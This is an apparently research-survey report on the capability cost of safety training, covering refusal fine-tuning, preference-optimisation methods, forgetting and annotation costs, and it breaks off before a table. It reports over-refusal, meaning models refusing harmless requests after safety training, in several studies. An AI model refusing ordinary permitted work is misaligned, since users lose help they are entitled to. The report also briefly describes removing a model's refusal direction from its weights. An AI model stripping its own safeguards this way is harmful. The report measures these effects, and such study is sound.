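*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest loss, in a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The study started with s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-instruct on worked solutions to hard problems. That training had made the model much better at reasoning and also much more willing to answer harmful questions. Huang, Hu and colleagues then tried to restore its safety by supervised fine-tuning, with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals.

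They compared two kinds of refusal. In the DirectRefusal dataset, every example had the same short thought followed by an immediate refusal. The second dataset was a sample from SafeChain, an existing dataset in which the model reasons at length before it responds. They measured reasoning with competition mathematics (AIME 2024), PhD-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500). They measured safety by asking 1,000 harmful questions that were not in the training data and having another model judge the answers. All figures are percentages.

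| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with direct refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but halved reasoning accuracy. Ten minutes of this training on eight graphics processors left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen-32B-instruct had been before it was trained to reason. Training on reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. The 7-point figure is somewhat uncertain because almost half of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2024, which has just 30 problems. The model's fall from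 40% to 30% on that test is a difference of three problems.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, using only GPQA to measure reasoning. Training on direct refusals lowered each model's score by about 15 points and reduced harmful answers to 6.3% and 1.2%. With reasoned refusals, one model, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1 point. The other, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

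The experiment shows that a simple sequence of reasoning training and then separate safety training can greatly reduce a model's ability. It is less clear how much of the loss comes from learning to be safe. The direct refusals contained no mathematics or science, and they trained the model 5,000 times to stop thinking after a short fixed passage. A model trained to think briefly will do badly at competition mathematics, even if that training had nothing to do with safety. To separate the two effects, one could train the same model on equally short answers to harmless questions and see whether it loses as much ability.

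For the same reason, the 31-point loss is a poor guide to how much commercial models lose. Huang and colleagues call their pipeline a simplified model of real production. DeepSeek's second stage for R1 used reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together, so a loss of reasoning would have counted against the model during training. Commercial developers can also mix reasoning problems into the safety data, adjust the number of examples and test the model at intervals, and few would release a model whose mathematics score had fallen from 92% to 49%.

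The safety score has a weakness too, because it rewards refusals that some users would count as a loss. For example, the team treats a question asking for the "f word" in Spanish as harmful, though a language learner might reasonably want to know it.

### Refusals of legitimate requests

Over-refusal is the refusal of legitimate requests, and researchers measure it with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The benchmark XSTest includes questions such as "how do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. OR-Bench has a broader collection of such prompts, and OR-Bench-Hard contains those hardest to distinguish from harmful ones. Ordinary ability tests miss over-refusal because mathematics problems rarely trigger it.

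Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, measured over-refusal, safety and answer quality together. They trained eight open base models to follow instructions, then trained each on a public set of safety preference labels using four methods. The first was ordinary DPO. The second, SafeDPO, also uses a safety label for each answer, so that a safe answer always beats an unsafe one. The third, identity preference optimization (IPO), aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, whereas DPO keeps pushing them apart. The fourth, their own method Suan, adds a separate penalty for moving the probability of either answer away from its starting value.

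DPO and SafeDPO made the models much harder to attack, but they also raised over-refusal and lowered answer quality. IPO kept quality high and over-refusal low, but added little safety. So on these eight models, the training method changed the alignment tax even though the preference data stayed the same. Suan came close to DPO on safety without raising over-refusal or lowering answer quality. However, Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned the settings for Suan, their own method, and used published defaults for the other three, so Suan's lead is probably somewhat exaggerated.

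One of their tests also shows how lost ability can look like safety. They trained Llama 3.1 using DPO with a very low β of 0.01, which lets the model move far from its starting point, and the quality of its answers collapsed. The attack success rate was then uninformative, because a model that writes nonsense gives attackers no useful help either. Safety scores therefore need to be read alongside quality scores.

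### The cost in different languages

Most over-refusal tests are in English. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested whether speakers of other languages lose more from safety training. They compared four open chat models with copies whose refusal mechanism had been removed. The removal method runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts and finds the direction in its internal representations that separates the two, much as in Young's theory. It then changes the weights so that the model can no longer write anything along that direction. This needs no further training, so no new training data can affect the comparison.

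The team took 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard and had GPT-4o translate them. For each prompt, GPT-5-mini judged whether the original model or the altered copy gave the more helpful answer, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. The "safety cost" is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy won, with ties counting as half. A score of 50 means the two are equally helpful, and a lower score means the original is more helpful. The table gives the average over the three benchmarks.

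| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 45.0 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax is consistently higher for users of other languages than for English speakers. The table supports this for Gemma and Qwen2.5, where the gap averages 19 and 11 points, respectively. The gap is less than 1 point for Llama, and for Qwen3 it is 10 points in the other direction. They attribute the Qwen3 result to its safety mechanism failing to engage outside English. Their safety figures only weakly support this explanation, because Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful prompts in English and to between 3.5% and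 10.2% in the other languages.

Most of the numbers in the table are also below 50, so the judge usually found the safety-trained model more helpful than the copy without refusals. In English, Gemma beat its copy more than 80% of the time. Safety training may have improved Gemma's answers to delicate questions, but removing the refusal mechanism may just as easily have damaged the copy, and the team accepts that the procedure can affect other abilities. We therefore can't use the table to measure the safety tax in any one language. The gaps between languages are more reliable if the procedure harms all languages about equally.

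Several checks suggest that it does. On general ability tests, the difference between original and copy was similar in every language, on average within about 2 points of the English figure. On ordinary prompts that should not trigger a refusal, the gap shrank from 19 points to 6 for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5, which links most of the effect to the safety mechanism. Longer answers also explain part of the gap, which fell to 13 points for Gemma and 8 for Qwen2.5 when the team kept only pairs of similar length.

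The team also trained two models for a comparison that did not rely on the removal procedure. Both started from Qwen3-8B-Base and learned from the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One was then trained on 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. The judge preferred the model without safety data 57.9% of the time in English and 41.6% on average in four other languages. This matches the pattern in the larger Qwen3 model and is good evidence that the removal procedure did not create it. But the team had the resources to run this check only for Qwen3, where English speakers lose more, and not for Gemma or Qwen2.5, where they lose less.

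A model with its refusal mechanism removed is at best a partial stand-in for one that never had safety training. If safety training made a model lose some knowledge of chemistry, removing the refusal mechanism would not restore it, so the comparison misses that kind of loss. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that researchers have located parts of some models that are associated with refusal, but that this does not mean that safety as a whole is an added filter. After the removal, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 66–84% of harmful English prompts, but Llama did so for only 30%, so much of Llama's safety training evidently remained.

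Refusals explain only some of the gap between languages. On OR-Bench-Hard, the languages with a higher alignment tax were mostly those in which the safety-trained model refused more often. On the other two benchmarks, refusal rates hardly differed, but the gap remained. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasons for each preference when both models had answered. The most common reasons were that the better answer gave more practical steps or examples, or covered more of the question. Counting refusals would therefore miss some of the loss, since a Korean user might get a polite and correct reply that leaves out the useful part.

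### When the tax is large, small or negative

These results are hard to compare because the trained models reached different levels of safety. In the experiments on s1.1-32B, training on direct refusals lowered reasoning scores by about 0.5 points for each point by which harmful answers fell, and training on reasoned refusals lowered them by about 0.25. But reasoned refusals still left 30.8% of answers harmful, and removing the next 30 points might have lowered reasoning scores much more per point. IPO seems to reduce capability very little, but it also added little safety. Canale proposes bringing every model to the same safety target before measuring the lost capability, and found no study that had done this across model sizes.

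With that reservation, the large losses come from narrow training at the final stage. Huang and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 refusals, and its reasoning became much worse. Small models are also more at risk, as are skills that the alignment data does not cover, such as translation in InstructGPT. Training for higher reward removes more capability.

The tax tends to be small when training continues to exercise the model's older skills, as PPO-ptx does. The synthetic text in *Alignment Pretraining* also appears to affect general capabilities only marginally. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method meant to make reasoning models safer without reducing their general ability. The method briefly fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, picks prompts of moderate difficulty, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

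Negative taxes appear mainly when the baseline is a raw base model and the test rewards following instructions, as in Anthropic's experiments with large models. Some definitions leave them out. *SAVeR²* defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning after safety training and counts any rise as zero, so averaging these figures across several models would overstate the typical loss.

Outsiders cannot measure the tax on the leading commercial models in any of these ways, because they would need a helpful-only version of the same model. Yoon and colleagues note that developers do not release such versions.

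## Why the source of the training answers changes the loss

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training s1.1-32B on short, identical refusals lowered its reasoning accuracy by 31 points, while training it on refusals with a full chain of thought lowered it by 7. Both sets taught the model to decline harmful requests. But a model that imitates an answer also learns its length, phrasing and layout, and the further these are from what the model would have written itself, the more training has to change the model.

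Training answers are on-policy if the model being trained wrote them, and off-policy if a person or another model did. SFT normally uses off-policy answers. For each token in an answer, training raises the token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. The increase is about ten times as large for a token with a probability of 0.01 as for one with a probability of 0.9. Off-policy answers contain many low-probability tokens, which cause larger changes to the weights. The model also uses those weights for mathematics and coding, so training can harm skills that the examples don't cover.

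The skills a model has learned most recently seem to be the most fragile. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 invented news articles. The model's score on hard mathematics problems fell from 49.9% to 24.5%, slightly below the 27.4% that the base model scored before any post-training. Instruction following fell from 80.7% to 65.8%, but the score on a test of reasoning about stories barely changed, and post-training had made little difference to that score in the first place. Safety training that comes last may therefore damage the skills that earlier post-training added.

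*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) predicts this kind of overwriting with a simple theory that treats a model as a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one. In this theory, SFT on new examples alone eventually reduces the old behaviour's share to zero. If a fifth of the examples show the old behaviour, its share settles at a fifth, which is the idea behind mixing in older data, as PPO-ptx does. Real models don't separate so cleanly into two behaviours, but the theory explains why imitation has no built-in way to preserve what the examples leave out.

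### Rewriting safety examples in the model's own words

If unfamiliar wording causes the loss, a developer could reduce it by rewording the safety examples without changing their message. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the earlier experiments. They used three public safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each. DirectRefusal contains the short, fixed refusals, STAR-1 contains longer reasoning based on written safety policies, and R1-ACT contains structured assessments of whether the request is harmful.

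The method has three steps:

1. The target model receives the chain of thought from an example and a request to express it in its own words. It rewrites the final answer separately.
2. A filter rejects any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or contains phrases that comment on the rewriting task. The original text then takes its place, so the number of examples stays the same.
3. The team fine-tunes the model on the result, with the same settings as for the original examples.

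Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and 38.3% of its responses to harmful requests were safe. The table gives both percentages after training.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
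| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the direct refusals recovered 30.2 points, about three quarters of the loss, and reduced safety by 3.2 points. The gain was 21.2 points on R1-ACT but only 3.4 on STAR-1. The larger s1.1-32B lost 21 points of reasoning accuracy with the original direct refusals and 8 with the rewritten ones. The safety average also depends on which tests are used. On a fourth safety test, BeaverTails, both R1-ACT models still gave harmful answers to 40% of the prompts.

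Xie and colleagues also trained the model on 100, 300 and 600 of the original direct refusals, and reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 to 16.4% with 600. They then fixed the total at 600 and increased the share of rewritten examples from none to all, which raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The model's solutions to mathematics problems also became more like those it wrote before safety training. But accuracy with 600 original refusals differed by 12.6 points between the two experiments, so the 3.4-point gain on STAR-1 could easily be due to chance.

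The 5,000-token limit also applied to the reasoning tests and covered both the thinking and the answer, so a reasoning model that ran out of tokens got no credit for a nearly finished solution. This might be why s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, while the ordinary assistant Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2% on the mathematics test MATH-500 here, but 71.2% in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The accuracies evidently depend a great deal on the test set-up, which could also distort the gains if rewriting changes the length or format of the trained model's answers.

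It is also unclear whether it matters which model rewrites the examples. Rewriting replaces a thousand copies of the same short thought with varied ones, which would help even if the model's own style were irrelevant. Having a different model rewrite the examples would separate the effect of variety from the effect of style.

The model learns to refuse from very few examples. Training on only ten raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3% with DirectRefusal, 98.2% with STAR-1 and 88.4% with R1-ACT. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. But the ten examples did not teach the models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Before training, s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest. After training on ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests, it refused 56%. After training on the full set of 959,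 which also contains harmless requests, it refused 19%.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Reinforcement learning uses on-policy answers, because the model writes an answer and training then makes it more or less probable. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning left scores on six older benchmarks nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older skills, most severely in mathematics.

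In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer general knowledge questions, and for SFT they used answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama. SFT raised accuracy on those questions by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the questions by 14.6 points without lowering the average on other tasks.

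One possible reason is that reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, which SFT doesn't train on. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by comparing on-policy and off-policy training, each with and without wrong answers. Both on-policy methods preserved older skills better because the model had written the answers it trained on, and including wrong answers made little difference.

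They explain the advantage with KL divergence. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. Reinforcement learning discards A and keeps the proportions of the others, so the model answers B 75% of the time and C 25%. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.75 ln(0.75/0.30) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.10), or about 0.92. Training on a dataset written by someone who always answers C makes the model answer C 100% of the time, with a divergence of ln(1/0.10), or about 2.3. Both models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the starting model. In a simplified setting, they proved that reinforcement learning ends at the correct solution with the smallest divergence.

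Their strongest evidence comes from a toy network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to say whether a digit was odd or even, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). They could also calculate which correct labels would minimise that divergence. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning's advantage over ordinary SFT comes from the answers it trains on rather than the algorithm. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

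### How well KL divergence explains forgetting

Later results support part of this explanation. In tests by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning had the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting, as the theory predicts. But the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 (an R² of 0.27 for a linear fit). When they trained a small Llama model on knowledge questions, SFT on the model's own initial answers produced less divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (39 against 48) but more forgetting (35 points against 29). They estimated the divergence from just 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

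Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a 3-billion-weight Qwen model retained more skill after reinforcement learning despite a larger KL divergence. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because they measured the divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one and started reinforcement learning from the model that had already gone through SFT.

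A more serious challenge is that SFT on outside answers need not cause much forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated several of the earlier comparisons with fewer examples per update and a lower learning rate, which makes each change to the weights smaller. On a tool-use task, these gentler settings reduced the gain in new skill by 1 point and preserved 9 points of old skill. In the knowledge-question experiment where Llama-3.1-8B had forgotten so much, SFT with the gentler settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. The usual practice of choosing the settings that score best on the new task had caused much of the forgetting.

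Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when training a model on its own initial answers, and found that the model forgot less but never learned the new task as well. Shenfeld and colleagues had varied their settings widely too. The disagreement may be due to the particular models, tasks and batch sizes used. Joshi and colleagues still found that one on-policy method had an advantage over SFT, because it was less sensitive to the choice of settings.

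On-policy training also doesn't prevent forgetting altogether. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model that handles images and text on five tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With a standard reinforcement learning method, accuracy averaged 59.3% when they tested each task immediately after training on it, and 48.5% when they tested all five at the end. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The drop with reinforcement learning was still substantial, at about 11 points, but it was roughly half the drop with SFT.

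This experiment also shows a limitation of the usual KL penalty, which compares the old and new models on prompts from the current task. A model can stay close to its earlier answers about financial charts and still change how it navigates. Across the model sizes that Luo and colleagues tested, adding the penalty impaired learning of new tasks and did not reliably improve retention. In theory, a small divergence on the old tasks limits the loss, but measuring that divergence requires data from those tasks.

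Forgetting also seems to depend on how different the model being trained is from the model that wrote the answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on the same answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. However, the Gemma model had already been through post-training and the smaller Qwen model had not, so the Gemma model also had more skills from recent training to lose.

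These findings make the success of Xie and colleagues' method somewhat surprising, because all its rewrites came from the model as it was before training. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a model trained on its own initial answers still forgot a lot. Generating new answers before each pass over the data mostly solved the problem, presumably because the answers then came from a more recent version of the model. Rewriting also didn't reliably help when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put the invented news articles into its own words. After training on the rewritten articles, it scored 63.9% on instruction following, compared with 65.8% after training on the originals.

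One explanation is that a model can't make an unfamiliar fact probable by rephrasing it. By contrast, s1.1-7B needed only ten examples to start refusing. Rewriting may therefore work best for behaviour the model is already capable of, and so suit refusals better than a company policy it has never seen.

### Other ways to limit the loss

Developers can also leave the training answers alone and change how the weights respond to them. Each approach has its own cost.

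| Approach | Computing | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting examples | one round of generation before training | no new examples |
| New answers before each pass | generation and checking for every pass | prompts with checkable answers |
| Gentler SFT settings | several trial runs | tests of the old skills |
| Averaging weights | no extra training, but several mixtures to test | tests of the old skills |
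| Gradient projection | extra gradient calculations during training | small samples of general tasks |
| Low-rank updates | less memory than full training | no general data required |
| Reinforcement learning with safety rewards | generation and grading throughout | harmful, harmless and reasoning prompts |

**Averaging weights.** A developer keeps the weights from before alignment and mixes them with the new ones:

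final weights = a × aligned weights + (1 − a) × original weights

With a = 0.5, every weight ends up halfway between its old and new values. This reduces both the changes that damaged older skills and the changes that improved alignment, which is why Lin and colleagues' model kept more of its skills but lost some reward. The right value of a depends on how much skill and how much reward the developer is willing to lose.

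**Projecting updates.** A gradient is a list of numbers describing how to change each weight to reduce an error. The method from Sun and colleagues periodically calculates gradients for small samples of general tasks, such as reasoning and truthful answering. It then removes the part of each safety update that lies along those gradients. For example, if a model has two weights, its reasoning depends only on the first, and the safety update is (−3, 4), the subtraction leaves (0, 4). The model still learns through the second weight, and its reasoning stays the same.

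When the team applied SFT and then DPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, projection increased the average performance gain from 34.0% to 42.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain rose from 19.7% to 33.0%. The protection covers only the skills in the sample. It is also exact only for very small steps, so many updates can still add up to a loss.

A language model's weights are arranged in large tables called matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes an original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of rank 16 have about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. Training can therefore change the model in only a small number of directions.

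Mou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,000 safe responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The third row of the table shows the effect of adding 12,000 general examples. Figures are percentages.

| Training | Successful jailbreaks | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 71.2 |
| All weights, safety data | 0.1 | 60.4 |
| All weights, safety and general data | 16.3 | 61.4 |
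| LoRA, safety data | 7.8 | 70.2 |

LoRA preserved nearly all of the mathematics score without any general data, but stopped fewer jailbreaks than full training on the safety data. Full training had a more extreme effect on Llama-3.1-8B, lowering its score on multiple-choice knowledge questions from 54.5% to 9.3%, while LoRA lowered it by only 1 point. Guessing among four options would have scored about 25%, so much of the drop under full training must come from refusals or badly formatted answers.

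Mou and colleagues attribute the result to safety changes occupying directions that the model's other abilities hardly use. A simpler possibility is that LoRA limits all learning. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on the invented news articles, LoRA preserved more of its instruction following and mathematics, but the model learned fewer of the new facts, scoring 35.6% compared with 40.9%.

LoRA can also be combined with rewriting. Xie and colleagues did this for s1.1-7B on a single graphics processor, using a compressed copy of the model. The model became safe, scoring 98.7%, with no measured loss of reasoning accuracy, which was 59.2%. But the comparison run, which used the original refusals, ended with the same average safety score as the untrained model. That training apparently had no effect, so the comparison cannot show how much of the success came from the rewriting.

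**Reinforcement learning with safety rewards.** *SAVeR²* combines on-policy training with a form of projection. After a warm-up on 100 examples, the model answers harmful prompts and receives separate rewards for assessing safety in its reasoning, avoiding malicious content, giving an answer consistent with that reasoning, and offering useful advice along with a refusal. GPT-4o scores all four, although the title describes the rewards as verifiable. A program can check only the rewards for the mathematics and code problems in the same training run.

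The projection applies only when a safety update would make reasoning worse. In the two-weight example, suppose increasing the first weight improves reasoning. An update of (3, 4) would then stay unchanged, although Sun and colleagues' method would still reduce it to (0, 4). *SAVeR²* also selects the reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety update. This allows each step to improve safety more, but it may leave the skills most at risk with the least protection.

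On a 7-billion-weight model, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. The versions with 1.5 billion and 14 billion weights improved slightly on general tests. Training these smaller models took between 1,000 and 3,000 examples and up to 160 steps on eight high-end graphics processors. The team trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, on 15,000 examples using 1,024 processors, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 1.3 points.

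Much of the benefit seems to come from combining the techniques. The 7-billion-weight model lost 3.8 points of general ability with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single safety score and 4.0 points when it imitated the STAR-1 examples, so on-policy training alone was barely better than imitation here. In Xie and colleagues' tests, s1.1-7B lost 17 points after training on the same STAR-1 data, another sign that the loss depends heavily on the model, settings and tests.

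The general tests also miss an increase in refusals. Before safety training, the 7-billion-weight model refused about 5% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Safety training without harmless examples raised the refusal rate to 48%. Adding harmless prompts and rewarding useful answers to them lowered the rate to 22%.

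## What feedback costs, and what human and AI labels buy

*SAVeR²* used GPT-4o to score answers, so the team paid for model access instead of contractors' time. Many developers now use AI labels because an AI judgement can cost less than a hundredth as much as a human one. The saving is only worthwhile if AI labels improve the model nearly as much as human labels do.

### The bill for a set of labels

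The cost of a set of preference labels has two parts:

total cost = fixed costs + price per label × number of labels

The fixed costs cover recruiting and screening annotators (the people who judge the answers), writing their instructions, and setting up a system to check their work. Suppose these come to $50,000 and each label costs another $2. Then 5,000 labels cost $60,000, or $12 each, while 100,000 labels cost $250,000, or $2.50 each. A small project therefore pays far more per label than the advertised $2. The cost of checking is only partly fixed, since more labels need more checks.

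OpenAI published how much computing it used to train InstructGPT, but not what the labour cost. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-weight model took 4.9, and reinforcement learning with pretraining text took 60, so together they added less than 2% to the computing used in pretraining. That figure omits the work of the 40 contractors and of the researchers who trained and supervised them. Leike's guess of 5–20% for the whole project suggests that most of the money went on people, although repeated and failed training runs would explain some of the difference.

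The number of labels varies widely. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of several public datasets of human preferences. OpenAI's 2020 summarization dataset has about 93,000 comparisons, Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data about 45,000, and Nvidia's 2025 HelpSteer3 about 18,000. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. At $1.30 per label, the price Banerjee and colleagues assume, a million labels cost $1.3 million before fixed costs. Olmo 3's 250,000 preference pairs came instead from GPT-4.1 and a simple heuristic, and Amazon's recipe used no new human labels.

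Despite these examples, developers' spending on human expertise has grown quickly. The company Mercor recruits professionals to write and judge training material. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, report that it took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large general-purpose models. Only part of that money buys preference labels. The experts also write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answers, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on experts' pay in Dagens PS.

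### What annotators earn

Pay depends mainly on expertise. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives the following estimates for early 2026, based on job sites and the company's own openings.

| Level | Typical work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | ranking answers, tagging text and images | $12–25 |
| Middle | judging answers in a language or subject, reviewing simple code | $25–53 |
| Expert | judging answers in medicine, law, finance or advanced science | $75–200 or more |

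Mercor publishes this page to attract recruits, so it has a reason to emphasize high pay. Other advertised rates are at least as varied. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from public listings, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Median rates ranged across platforms from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing, and from $20 to $141 for law. Part of the spread comes from platforms hiring in different countries, but even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The highest rates are maximums for rare specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of offers of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for condensed matter physicists, and up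 to $120 for software engineers.

Workers often receive less than these advertisements suggest. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another three without pay earns about $13.60 an hour overall. With eight unpaid hours, the figure falls below $12. The survey covers data work in general, including rating search results, and its 160 respondents may not represent the industry.

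Developers also pay more than workers earn, because the recruiting company takes a share. A Chinese summary of the same reporting on Mercor, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), puts the contractors' share at about two thirds of revenue. This is consistent with Mercor's advertised payments to its experts of $4 million a day. The company's revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June, or about $5.5 million a day, and two thirds of that is $3.7 million.

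### The price of an expert's label

Converting hourly pay into a price per label requires an assumption about how long each label takes. Suppose a doctor spends 20 minutes comparing two long answers about a drug interaction, including the time to read both, check a guideline and write a short explanation. At $150 an hour, the doctor earns $50. If the doctor receives two thirds of what the developer pays, the label costs $75. A general annotator who earns $20 an hour and needs five minutes to compare two short answers earns $1.67, and the developer pays $2.50 at the same markup.

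Collecting 10,000 labels would cost $25,000 with general annotators and $750,000 with doctors. Having a second doctor judge every pair would raise the cost to $1.5 million. Halving the 20 minutes would halve the cost, as would halving the hourly rate.

This gives clients a reason to allow less time per task. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor on a project for a leading AI company describes the client sharply cutting task times and withholding pay for tasks that ran over. In a survey of workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of those who had estimated times for their tasks felt the times were often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Paying less per label may therefore lead to less careful judgements.

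Screening experts is expensive too. Mercor says it accepts 1–2% of applicants, according to Bianet, which means 50 to 100 applicants for each person hired. If a recruiter spent $20 of time on each applicant, screening would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per hire. Mercor instead has an AI system conduct the first interview, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. The company also requires time-tracking software, partly because it has caught contractors using AI to critique the AI's answers. The developer then pays an expert's price for a judgement that a model could have supplied for about a cent.

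### Labels from a language model

*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in December 2022, introduced the main method for replacing human annotators. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers to harmful prompts according to these principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revised answers. A model then used the same principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices served as preference labels for harmlessness. People still provided the labels for helpfulness.

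The reward model learned from both kinds of label, so the experiment did not show how well AI feedback would work alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google tested that directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where "RLAIF" means reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They took existing datasets in which people had compared pairs of answers, then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels that a large language model, PaLM 2 Large, gave the same pairs. They used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 by reinforcement learning.

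To label a pair of summaries, the large model read the original text and both summaries and wrote out its reasoning. The team then recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the better summary. Language models often favour an answer because of its position, so the team repeated the question with the summaries in reverse order and averaged the results. If a summary received a probability of 0.8 when shown first and 0.6 when shown second, its label would be 0.7, whereas human labellers for the same dataset only picked the better summary.

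People judged the trained models. The table shows how often they preferred one model's answers to another's.

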